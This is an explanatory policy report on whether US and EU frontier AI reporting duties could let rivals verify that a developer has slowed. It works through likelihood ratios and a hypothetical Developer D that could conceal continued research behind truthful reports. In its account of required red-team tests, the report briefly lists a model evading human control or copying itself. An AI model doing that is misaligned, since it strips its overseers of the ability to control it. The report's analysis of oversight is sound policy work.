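# Frontier AI reporting requirements and whether they could show that a developer has slowed

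## What slowing means and how much a report can show

Frontier AI reporting requirements are legal duties on the companies that build the most advanced AI models to tell a government, the public or both how they train and test their models and what risks they have found. An executive order that President Biden signed in the United States in October 2023, the European Union's AI Act and a transparency law that California passed in 2025 all set out to impose such duties. President Trump later revoked the executive order. The purpose of these requirements is safety oversight, but by 2026 the disclosures had a possible second use. Some developers had begun to talk about deliberately slowing down, and their rivals would want to know whether they had done so.

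### Why others would have to see a slowdown

Anthropic has made the most explicit offer to slow. In its *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who heads the company's research institute, wrote that Anthropic expected to slow or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same "in a verifiable manner". The condition follows from competition, since a company that stops alone falls behind those that continue. Clark and Favaro thought that a pause by one company would mostly change which company led. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) likens the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players would both gain by cooperating but each has reason to defect.

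Other companies have committed to less. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", which thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* with endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic. The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, but they did not promise to slow, and the petition does not mention verification. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported experts' view that no single company can credibly slow on its own, and that the labs want neutral, government-backed guidance to verify that a slowdown is happening. One signatory, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, wanted to begin with stronger domestic transparency about frontier training, internal deployment and the pace of progress, but added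 that transparency alone would not solve an international race.

Lawmakers have been more direct. In September 2026, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026), in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, called on the companies to negotiate a shared pacing framework that third parties could independently verify. The five signatories, who include California senator Scott Wiener, sponsored the frontier AI laws of New York, Illinois and California.

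It is hard to check whether a rival has slowed. Clark and Favaro point out that a training run is far easier to conceal than a missile silo, that its inputs have many other uses, and that whoever continues in secret while the rest wait could take the lead. They cite the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as proof that states can verify limits on a complex technology, but note that such regimes took decades to build. The main reason to ask what the reporting laws could contribute is that they already exist.

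### Slowing, and four things that resemble it

Slowing means a real fall in the rate at which a developer's most capable models improve, whether or not the developer has released them. A developer can therefore slow without stopping. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the same distinction in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and he expected progress to still seem fast. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines pacing the frontier, but in terms of dates, as moderating when developers build AIs above a specified level of capability.

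Whether a developer has slowed also depends on the baseline. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. According to the update, METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. A company in that position could slow to one and a half times its old rate and still be improving its models faster than it did in 2024. The sensible baseline is the recent pace, because that is the pace a rival is being asked to give up.

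Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, argue that a developer can slow AI development in only two ways. It can cut one of the inputs, such as computing power or the labour of people and AI systems, or it can adopt a safeguard that makes those inputs less productive. This gives a rough test for claims of slowing, and four kinds of event can fail it even though they look like a slowdown from outside.

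One form of slowing is to postpone a training run, though the developer may keep its researchers and chips busy with other work. Anthropic delayed the start of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, according to the announcement quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). (Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text.) In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) put the delay into a forecasting model built by his group, the AI Futures Project. With other research continuing, the delay pushed back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which he thought was a slight underestimate. Amodei called the same six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more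 than a few months apart. Six weeks can therefore matter a good deal to a company's commercial lead while barely changing the date at which a capability arrives.

A smaller training run is weak evidence that a developer has slowed. Developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same amount of computing, so a new model can outperform its predecessor after a run half the size. They can also move computing from the one large run to many experiments or to later stages of training.

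A delayed public release is little evidence that a developer's research has slowed, because its staff may have been using the model for months. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not reveal to the public until 7 April. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with it as without any AI, though Anthropic suspected that the true gain was somewhat lower. Keeping a new model from the developer's own researchers does slow the work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate that making a company wait 60 days before using a new model for AI research would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by about four months. The delay is no longer than that because research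 continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. This estimate and Lifland's come from the same forecasting model, so neither confirms the other, but the mechanism is plausible without the numbers.

A public promise is weak evidence of a company's intentions, because a company can publish one about as easily whether or not it means it. Anthropic called for a way to pause days after it had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* (2026) reported that sceptics saw such pronouncements as business strategy, though they may be wrong about the motive.

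### What goes into a better model

The reporting laws measure the size of a training run in operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting a very large set of internal numbers until its outputs improve, and a large run takes so many operations that people write the total as a power of ten. Both the 2023 order and California's law begin to treat a model as frontier at 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second. At that rate, one chip would need some 3,000 years to reach 10^26, and a hundred thousand chips would need less than twelve days.

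Training compute is the number of operations used to train one model. Research compute is all the computing a developer uses for research and development, including failed experiments and models it never releases, so it can be much larger. Larsen and Dean give a breakdown of a developer's computing in which 64% goes to research that makes models more capable, 19% to serving customers, and 4% to research with little effect on capabilities. The percentages are invented, but the categories are useful. In research on capabilities they include training new models, making and filtering data, experimenting with better methods, and running existing models to support any of these. They concede that the boundary is hard to define precisely. Some of the computing that serves customers also contributes to training, for instance when a company trains on the conversations.

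Better training methods are the next ingredient. They let a company train the same model with less computing, or a better one with the same amount. A small test at Anthropic gives some idea of how such gains come about. The company gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and has it make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns against reading these multiples as real-world training speedups, because they depend so much on how slow the starting code was. Comparing models on the same task is more informative, and it shows AI taking over part of the work that used to need a researcher.

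The last ingredient is AI doing AI research, which the older rules were least designed to cover. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration at the company was due to AI. This kind of work can be very cheap. In one Anthropic project, AI agents worked on the open safety research problem of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They tried to close the performance gap between a strong model trained under weak supervision and the same model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% of it over 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000 in computing. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

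If an hour on a chip like the H100 costs two dollars, $18,000 buys about 3 × 10^22 operations, roughly one three-thousandth of the 10^26 at which the laws begin to cover a training run. A developer could run hundreds of projects at that price without coming near the threshold.

### How much a report should change a reader's mind

Some reports would be good evidence that a developer has slowed, while others would be nearly worthless. The information content of a report is how far it should change a reader's estimate of the probability that the developer has slowed. It is measured by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the report if the developer has slowed divided by the probability of seeing it if the developer has not.

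Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer has slowed. The reader then sees a report that would appear 90% of the time if the developer had slowed and 60% of the time if it had not. Among 100 such developers, 20 would have slowed, and 18 of those would produce the report. Of the 80 that had not slowed, 48 would also produce it. So 18 of the 66 reports would come from developers that had slowed, and the reader should raise the estimate only from 20% to about 27%.

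If the report instead appeared only 5% of the time when the developer had not slowed, 18 reports would still come from developers that slowed, but only 4 would come from the others. About 82% of the reports (18 of 22) would then come from developers that slowed.

The general rule uses odds in place of percentages:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. In the first case the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, which raises the odds to 0.375, or a 27% chance. In the second case it is 0.9 / 0.05 = 18, which raises the odds to 4.5, or an 82% chance. A ratio of 1 would leave the estimate at 20%, and the ratio for a public promise is close to 1.

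In both examples, 90% of slowed developers produce the report. The answers differ because a developer that had not slowed could produce the same report more easily in one example than in the other, and much of the argument about the three laws depends on how easily it could do so. A missing report can also be informative. In the first example, 10% of the slowed developers and 40% of the others produce no report, so a reader who looks for one and finds none should lower the probability that the developer has slowed from 20% to about 6%.

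Several weak reports can add up, but only if they are independent. Two independent reports with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each would together raise the probability that a developer has slowed from 20% to 36%. If both rest on the same internal spreadsheet, which no outsider has seen, the second adds next to nothing. All these percentages are judgements, because nobody has a record of developers that did and did not slow from which to calculate them. The method is mainly useful because it makes readers estimate how often a developer that had not slowed would disclose the same thing.

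### Five questions for every law

The wording of a reporting duty affects the likelihood ratio in several ways, and five questions bring most of them out.

- Which quantity must the developer report? The training compute of a single model is a different thing from research compute, and neither directly measures how capable the best unreleased model is.
- When must it report? A notice before a run begins could show that a planned run has not started. A document that comes out with a finished model cannot show anything about the months in which no model appeared.
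- How precisely? If a company rounds its research compute to the nearest power of ten, a fall from 10^28 to 5 × 10^27 operations disappears, because both round to 10^28.
- Who sees the report? Anthropic's offer depends on what other developers can verify. A confidential filing to a government agency does nothing for them unless the agency passes something on.
- Who checks it? Without a check, the reader relies on the developer's word. Larsen and Dean want an independent auditor to verify figures on computing, because a company could otherwise obey a limit on some of its chips and hide or misreport the rest. Amodei would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, and compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.

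These questions interact. An exact figure that nobody has checked may be less useful than a rough one that an auditor has confirmed. A quantity that has little to do with progress is uninformative even if the developer reports it promptly and publicly.

### Developer D

To compare the laws on equal terms, we can apply each one to the same invented company, Developer D. Training D's last model took 6 × 10^26 operations. Its next training run, due to start within weeks, should take 2 × 10^27, a little over three times as many. D uses 10^28 operations of research compute a year, about what 320,000 H100 chips would perform running continuously. The planned run would use a fifth of that total, occupying all the chips for about ten weeks.

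D can be in any of three situations.

| Situation | Next training run | Research compute per year | What the research compute goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pace | Goes ahead as planned | 10^28 operations | The new run and the usual experiments |
| Real slowing | Starts nine months late | 5 × 10^27 operations | Half the previous amount of research |
| Concealed continuation | Starts nine months late | 10^28 operations | Experiments below 10^26 operations each, and research done by an unreleased model |

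Under real slowing, D waits to start its big run and also halves its research compute, and the example assumes that its models then improve more slowly. Under concealed continuation, D also waits, but it still spends 7.5 × 10^27 operations on research over the nine months, enough for about 75 experiments of nearly 10^26 operations each. In practice D would run many smaller experiments and use part of the computing to have its unreleased model do research. When the big run starts, D can use the better methods it developed over those nine months.

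D could do this without lying. Suppose it truthfully reports that it has begun no training run above 10^26 operations in the past nine months. Before the report, a reader put the chances at 60% for ordinary pace, 20% for real slowing and 20% for concealed continuation. At ordinary pace the report would be false, so an honest D could not make it. In each of the other two cases, D would make it, say, 90% of the time. The reader can therefore rule out ordinary pace, leaving the other two equally likely, so the chance of real slowing is 50%. A reader who trusted D more, and began with 5% for concealment and 75% for ordinary pace, would end at 80%. The two readers differ because they began with different opinions of D, and the report does not help either of them tell real slowing from concealment.

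A report on research compute would be stronger evidence. Suppose D reports that it has halved its total research compute, and an auditor has checked the figure against D's own records and chips. Such a report might appear 90% of the time if D had really slowed, and 5% of the time if D were concealing compute on chips the auditor never found. The first reader, who began at 20%, would then be about 82% confident that D had slowed.

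## The 2023 United States executive order and its reports on training runs

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023 (*Executive Order 14110*, 2023). Most of the order gave instructions to federal agencies, but Section 4.2 also affected private companies. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to require them to report on their most powerful models, including models they had only planned. A government that hears about a training run in advance might also notice if the run does not start.

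### What section 4.2 required

The duty applied to companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) that are trained on broad data and work across many contexts. They also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control.

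Companies had to report to the government, on an ongoing basis, any current or planned activities related to training, developing or producing these models, and the physical and digital security around the training process. This part of section 4.2 is the most relevant to whether a developer has slowed. The word "planned" covers runs that have not begun, and "related to" is broad enough to cover experiments and data work as well as the runs themselves. But the order listed no figures that companies had to supply, so what the government learned would depend on the questions the Commerce Department asked.

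Companies also had to report who owned and held each model's weights (the stored parameters that let anyone with enough chips run the model) and how they protected those weights. A developer guards its weights whether it is speeding up or slowing down, so this information is almost useless as evidence of its pace.

Safety test results are more useful for judging whether a developer has slowed. Companies had to report how each model they had developed, released or not, performed in red-team testing, in which testers attack a system to find flaws and dangerous behaviour, and what they had done to improve the results. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued its planned guidance on such tests, the reports had to include any tests of whether a model could help people obtain biological weapons, find and exploit software vulnerabilities, influence real or virtual events,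 or copy itself. If a company had run the same tests on one internal model after another, its reports would have shown how quickly some dangerous abilities were growing, which is closer to the meaning of slowing than a count of operations. But the government could not rely on getting such a series because, as Thomas Woodside pointed out in a 2024 article for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the order left it unclear whether companies had to test their models or only to report the tests they chose to run.

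The remaining item covered large computing clusters, which are sets of chips wired together closely enough to train one model. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed one had to report its existence, location and total computing power. These reports give an upper limit on a company's research compute, since it cannot perform more operations than its chips allow, but they do not show how much of that capacity the company uses. Developer D would report the same chips after halving its research, unless it had given some of them up.

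The order left the Secretary of Commerce to define which models and clusters were large enough to require reporting, and set default thresholds in the meantime. The threshold for a model was 10^26 operations in training, or 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data. The threshold for a cluster was 10^20 operations per second, with all the machines in one data centre and connected by network links of over 100 gigabits per second. About 100,000 H100 chips could theoretically reach 10^20 operations per second.

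The order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, a law for preparing American industry to support national defence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that carried out section 4.2, set out the relevant powers in the Federal Register (2024). The president may obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", inspect books and premises, and take sworn testimony. The Act expressly allows the government to collect information for studies of whether the country's industry can support its defence, and BIS treated its questions about AI as such a study. These powers are much wider than those BIS later used.

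### The survey of January 2024

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's 90-day deadline, to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models. On the same day, the law firm Akin's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024) summarised remarks by Gina Raimondo, the Commerce Secretary, that companies would have to tell the government about models they trained with a significant amount of computing power and about their safety testing. Three days later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) confirmed that the administration had used the Defense Production Act to compel reports, including on safety test results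 and large computing clusters.

Little else about the survey is public. According to another law firm's summary, Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, Commerce had already collected initial responses from major AI developers and computing providers by the time it proposed permanent rules. None of these accounts reproduces the questions or names a company that answered them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release for the permanent rules, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), calls the exercise a "pilot survey".

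The government therefore had only one set of answers about training, which could not show a change of pace. BIS could have compared the companies' stated plans with what they later did, or asked the same questions again and compared the figures. It proposed something like the second approach, with reports every quarter.

Section 4.2 also required the Commerce Department to propose regulations under which American cloud providers would report foreign customers who used their chips to train large models. The White House announced the draft rule in January 2024, but it did not get beyond a proposal in that first round. Such reports are relevant to verification because they would come from the supplier of the computing, which keeps its own records of use and has less reason than the developer to hide a run. The order applied the requirement only to foreign customers, however, so it would not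 have provided a second source on an American developer.

### The quarterly notices that BIS proposed

BIS announced its proposed rule on 9 September 2024 and published it two days later. It would have applied to "covered U.S. persons", which included companies organised under American law, their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States.

Each quarter, such a company would have had to email BIS if it was engaged in an "applicable activity" or planned to be within six months. The applicable activities were conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations, and acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. The notices would have been due on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January. Because each had to include activities planned for the next six months, a run planned well in advance would have appeared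 in two notices before it began.

The notice had to identify the activity but not the number of operations, so a company could send the same short email for a run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations as for one of 2 × 10^27. BIS would get the detail by sending questions, which the company had to answer within 30 calendar days. The company had 14 days to correct any answer BIS found incomplete, and seven days to respond to a request for clarification. The questions had to cover the subjects in the order (training activities, weights, red-team results and other matters of safety or national security) but could also cover others.

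A company whose large runs had ended still had to send BIS an affirmation that it had no applicable activities for each of the seven quarters after a notice. After seven affirmations in a row, or 21 months, it could stop reporting until it had something to report.

All of this would have been confidential, because the Defense Production Act forbids the government to disclose such information unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defence.

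The rule departed from the order's wording in ways that affect what a developer could do without sending a notice. The order's default threshold applied to the operations used to train a model, while the rule's applied to the operations in a training run. The rule defined a training run as "any process by which an AI model learns from data", including later stages such as reinforcement learning. If a company took a finished model that had needed 6 × 10^26 operations and improved it with a further 9 × 10^25, the improved model would be over the order's threshold. Under the rule, the company could argue that the second process was a separate run and fell below the threshold. BIS could also have read the definition as adding the stages together, and the text allows either reading.

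The order applied to anyone who possessed a large cluster, but the rule required notice when someone came into possession of one, so a company would not have had to give new notice of chips it already had. The rule was broader in another respect, because it dropped the condition that the machines be in a single data centre. It would have covered a cluster spread over several buildings if the links between them exceeded 300 gigabits per second.

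When it published the rule, BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. It noted that few if any models then in use had needed as many as 10^26 operations, so for models, the rule would mainly have collected plans in its first years. BIS estimated that respondents would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on reporting. Split among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months of one person's time.

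### What commenters wanted to change

BIS took comments until 11 October 2024. Industry groups mainly objected to how often developers would have to report. CCIA (2024), a trade association of computer and communications companies, asked for reports once or twice a year and 60 days to answer questions. It also considered the 5,000-hour estimate far too low. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) argued that BIS had not justified quarterly reporting and recommended annual reports.

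Detecting a slowdown depends heavily on how often companies report. If BIS had accepted annual notices and kept the six-month window, a company that filed in January would have reported its plans only until July. It could then have decided in August to start a run in September, and BIS would not have learned about the run until the following January, perhaps after it had finished. BIS would also have had only one chance a year to see that a company had dropped a run from its plans.

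Several nonprofits thought quarterly notices could be too slow or too thin. In its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy said BIS should be able to request extra reports, because a quarterly schedule could miss a rapid breakthrough. Encode, an advocacy group, thought a quarterly survey was generally adequate but agreed that BIS might sometimes need reports off schedule. It also saw an advantage in BIS's ability to change its questions and thresholds as the technology changed. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, called the quarterly report a good first step but a "snapshot" of limited use unless companies added context.

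The proposals from Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, would have done most to reveal a change of pace, though Palisade made them for national security reasons. It wanted companies to forecast when they or others would build models with certain dangerous abilities. BIS could compare each forecast with the last, and a developer that was really slowing should move its own dates back. Palisade also wanted BIS to interview employees every quarter, selecting them from a roster covering several teams, and to give staff a protected or anonymous way to report that their company's reports were misleading. Getting a dozen people from different teams to give the same false account is much harder than writing one careful answer to a written question. Palisade also asked for notice within five days of any major capability improvement with imminent implications for national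 defence. The proposed rule contained none of these measures.

Other critics questioned whether operations were the right thing to count. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, Omaar warned that computing thresholds could miss high-performing models and burden open-source projects. The first concern also applies to detecting a slowdown, since better training methods can make up for a smaller run.

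Section 4.2 also drew a legal objection. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, argued that it stretched the Defense Production Act beyond its text and history, because the Act has traditionally been used to boost production, build stockpiles and put defence orders first, which have little to do with compulsory disclosure. BIS in effect answered with the passage on industry studies, which does support collecting information on what an industry can do. No court ruled on whether that passage would support a permanent system of quarterly reports from AI developers.

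### Developer D under the proposed rule

Suppose the rule had taken effect and it is early April. Developer D plans to begin its next training run, of 2 × 10^27 operations, on 10 May and finish about ten weeks later. D filed notices for its previous large run, which ended last year, so it must now send BIS either a notice or an affirmation every quarter. In the ordinary-pace situation, the run goes ahead as planned. In the real-slowing and concealed-continuation situations, D decides in early April to postpone the run by nine months, to 10 February. D buys no new cluster in any of the three.

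| Due date | Plans it must cover | Ordinary pace | Real slowing | Concealed continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 April | Until 15 October | Notice: run starts in May | Affirmation of no activity | Affirmation of no activity |
| 15 July | Until 15 January | Notice: run under way | Affirmation of no activity | Affirmation of no activity |
| 15 October | Until 15 April | Notice: run ended in July | Notice: run starts in February | Notice: run starts in February |

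If D is honest, the affirmations distinguish ordinary pace from the other two situations. They don't distinguish real slowing from concealment, because D sends the same emails on the same dates in both. Its experiments of just under 10^26 operations are not applicable activities, however many it runs, and neither is research by its unreleased model. The reader who initially gave real slowing a 20% probability would again end at 50%.

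D produces these affirmations only because its delay is long. A company with a run due within weeks has to postpone it by more than about five months to move it outside the window, so a delay like the six weeks Anthropic announced in November 2026 would not have led to an affirmation.

The affirmation covers clusters as well as training runs, so D could not send one if it planned to acquire a large new cluster within six months. This could have helped show whether D had slowed, because a company that carries on at full speed is more likely to need new chips than one that has halved its research. Suppose the chance of a new cluster in that period is 30% if the developer has slowed and 60% if it has secretly continued. The probability of an affirmation is then 70% in the first case and 40% in the second, a likelihood ratio of 1.75, which would raise a reader's estimate that the developer had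 slowed from 50% to about 64%. Even with these favourable figures, the evidence is modest. Companies order clusters long in advance, and a developer that had slowed its research might still take delivery of one to serve customers. D also does not need a new cluster, since its existing chips can supply the 10^28 operations a year that it uses.

### Whether follow-up questions could have closed the gap

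BIS could have asked about almost everything the notices left out. The rule let it ask about any activities related to training or developing dual-use foundation models, and the rule's definition of such a model mentions parameters and dangerous abilities but no number of operations. BIS could therefore have asked D how much research compute it used last quarter, how many runs it carried out between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, how its best unreleased model scored on a fixed set of tests, and when its researchers began using that model. Precise answers every quarter would have been good evidence of D's pace.

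Once BIS asks for total research compute, D can conceal that the figure is unchanged only by sending a false one. Suppose D would report a halving 90% of the time if it had really halved its research compute, and 30% of the time if it had not. A reported halving would then have a likelihood ratio of 3, which would raise a 50% estimate that D had halved its research compute to 75%. An auditor or an inspection of D's records would lower the 30%, making the report stronger evidence. The Defense Production Act allows such inspections, but the proposed rule did not provide for them.

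BIS would send questions only after a company gave notice of applicable activities, so a company that affirmed it had none would receive no questions. In the example, D sends affirmations in April and July. Its next notice comes on 15 October, and if BIS replied at once, D's answers would be due in the middle of November. BIS could ask what D had done since April and might well find out, but by then seven months would have passed and the run would be three months away. If D put off its run indefinitely, BIS would receive no notice, and after seven affirmations it would stop receiving those too.

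A slowdown would have been easier for BIS to examine if it began just after a notice rather than just before. If D had filed its notice on 15 April and decided to postpone on 1 May, BIS's questions might have reached it just as it was changing its plans. The July affirmation would then have shown BIS that a run had been removed from D's list, and BIS could have asked D to clarify its earlier answers within seven days. A developer that wanted to avoid questions could have planned around these dates.

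The Act let BIS demand information without waiting for a notice, so it could bypass the trigger. It had done so in January 2024, when it sent a mandatory survey to companies it chose itself. The proposed rule left that power in place, and a second survey, timed to arrive during D's nine months, could have asked every question listed above. The gap was therefore in the routine reporting that BIS proposed, and an official who suspected something could have worked around it. The gap still matters because an affirmation of no activity gives an official little reason to suspect anything, and because BIS wanted the information for defence planning and had no task of checking whether developers kept promises to slow.

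The government would have kept even a complete set of answers confidential, so D's rivals, who would have to decide whether to slow as well, would not have seen the notices or affirmations. The president could have released the information by determining that withholding it harmed national defence, but a company could not have required this, even to prove its own restraint through BIS. D could have published its own copy of an affirmation. Its rivals would then have known that D had told the government it planned no large run for six months, which is stronger evidence than a press release, but they would have been no better able than BIS to tell real slowing from concealment.

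### Revocation and the voluntary arrangements that followed

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 with Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records. Woodside had warned a year earlier that a future president could do this, and had urged Congress to put the reporting duty into a statute. BIS had closed the comment period on its proposed rule only three months before the revocation and had not issued a final rule, so no company ever owed it a quarterly notice or an affirmation. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still lists the rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), as a proposal.

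The revocation ended the instruction to collect reports. The Defense Production Act remained in force, since an executive order cannot repeal a statute, but after January 2025 the federal government relied on developers' cooperation. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department, tests models before release when developers agree. According to the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, Anthropic and OpenAI have taken part since 2024, and many other leading companies joined in May 2026. The Congressional Research Service notes that the early agreements gave NIST access to major new models before and after release but did not make the test results public.

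Trump added a second voluntary channel on 2 June 2026 with *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which concerns cyberattacks. The order told agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order rules out using its provisions to create mandatory licensing, and it does not require developers to report on their training runs, computing or research.

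Commentators disagree about how voluntary the arrangement is. The law firm WilmerHale, in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, stressed that the government has no veto and that developers decide when to release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) called the framework "voluntary" in name only. The second view has some support, since the Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The terms are hard to assess from outside. The administration finalised the framework in August (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026) but had not published it by September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). It was still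 unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote that it was unclear which models it covered.

Whatever the terms, the framework covers models on their way to release. Developer D, with its next model at least nine months away, would have nothing to submit under real slowing. Under concealed continuation, it could withhold its unreleased model and would have no duty to mention it. If D did submit each new model, the agencies could compare the models' scores on one classified test and see how fast their hacking abilities were improving. That would be direct evidence about capability, which the quarterly notices were not designed to provide. But it would cover only one ability and only the models D chose to submit, and no rival could see it.

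## The EU AI Act's notification duty and model documentation

The American rule never took effect, but since 2 August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has required reports from developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The Act's duties cover any developer that puts such a model on the EU market, including an American company with European customers. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces them through its AI Office and has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to make models that were already on the market in August 2025 comply.

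Two duties in the EU AI Act might help show whether a developer has slowed. The developer must notify the Commission of its most powerful models, usually before it trains them, and must keep technical documentation on every model it releases.

### The notice under Article 52

The notification duty covers models with "systemic risk", the Act's class for models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. The Act presumes a model belongs to this class once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the 2023 American order. According to the current wording on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the developer must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition "or it becomes known that it will be met".

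Those last words cover planned runs. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that developers have to plan large runs and allocate computing to them in advance, so they can know before training whether the total will pass the threshold. The guidelines therefore tell developers to estimate the total before the large pretraining run starts and to notify the Commission within two weeks if the estimate is above 10^25. Developers with lower estimates have to keep monitoring the total. The guidelines do not bind developers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

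A notice may still arrive after training has begun. If a developer completes its estimate the day before the run starts, the notice falls due almost two weeks into training.

The notice should give the estimated number of operations to two significant figures (the guidelines' example is 2.3 × 10^25) and describe how the developer arrived at it. The email that BIS proposed in 2024 did not have to include a number, but BIS wanted a new email every quarter, while the EU notice is due once per model. The guidelines do not list the training start date among the things the notice should contain.

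A developer that disputes the classification supplies much more information. It can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, and the guidelines strongly advise it to support this with forecasts of benchmark scores, the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the training techniques. Capability forecasts would be good evidence of pace, but a company at the frontier could hardly make this argument about its best new model, so the most informative notices would come from developers behind the frontier, whose pace matters least.

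The Commission also expected a one-off set of notices in August 2025. Any developer that was training a model of this class on 2 August, or planning to train one for later release, had two weeks to report it. Like the American survey of January 2024, the notices would have shown companies' plans at one moment, though they were also to include a number for each run.

### Which operations count

Under the guidelines, a developer generally has to count all computing that contributes to the finished model's capabilities. This includes computing used for pretraining, for later stages that adjust the model's parameters, and for generating private synthetic data (training material that another model writes). If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the computing used to generate all 100.

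Some kinds of computing need not count:

- tests that do not improve the model, such as evaluations and red-teaming;
- exploratory research whose benefit is only what people learn from it, for example a more efficient way of training;
- failed experiments in generating synthetic data;
- the training of a parent model in distillation, a technique in which a model learns from the outputs of another, usually larger, one;
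- the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score a model's answers during reinforcement learning.

The exclusions make sense for judging how dangerous one model might be, but they leave out most of the compute that matters for judging pace. Developer D's planned run takes only a fifth of its research compute for the year. The rest goes mainly to experiments, and the Commission's count excludes those that only teach D's researchers something. The distillation rule opens another gap. If a developer trained a very large model, kept it in-house and released a smaller one trained on its outputs, the smaller model's count would include the compute used to generate that training data, but not the compute used to train the large model.

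The number is also softer than two significant figures suggest. The guidelines accept any method of estimation so long as the developer judges the result accurate to within 30%. One method multiplies four quantities:

operations = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second per chip × share of the peak achieved

D's next run would use 2 × 10^27 operations if 320,000 chips ran for 72 days (6.2 million seconds) and achieved their full speed of 10^15 operations a second. The guidelines' worked examples assume that chips achieve half their theoretical peak. The developer supplies all four figures (the number of chips, the duration, the chip speed and the share of that speed achieved) and has to document its assumptions.

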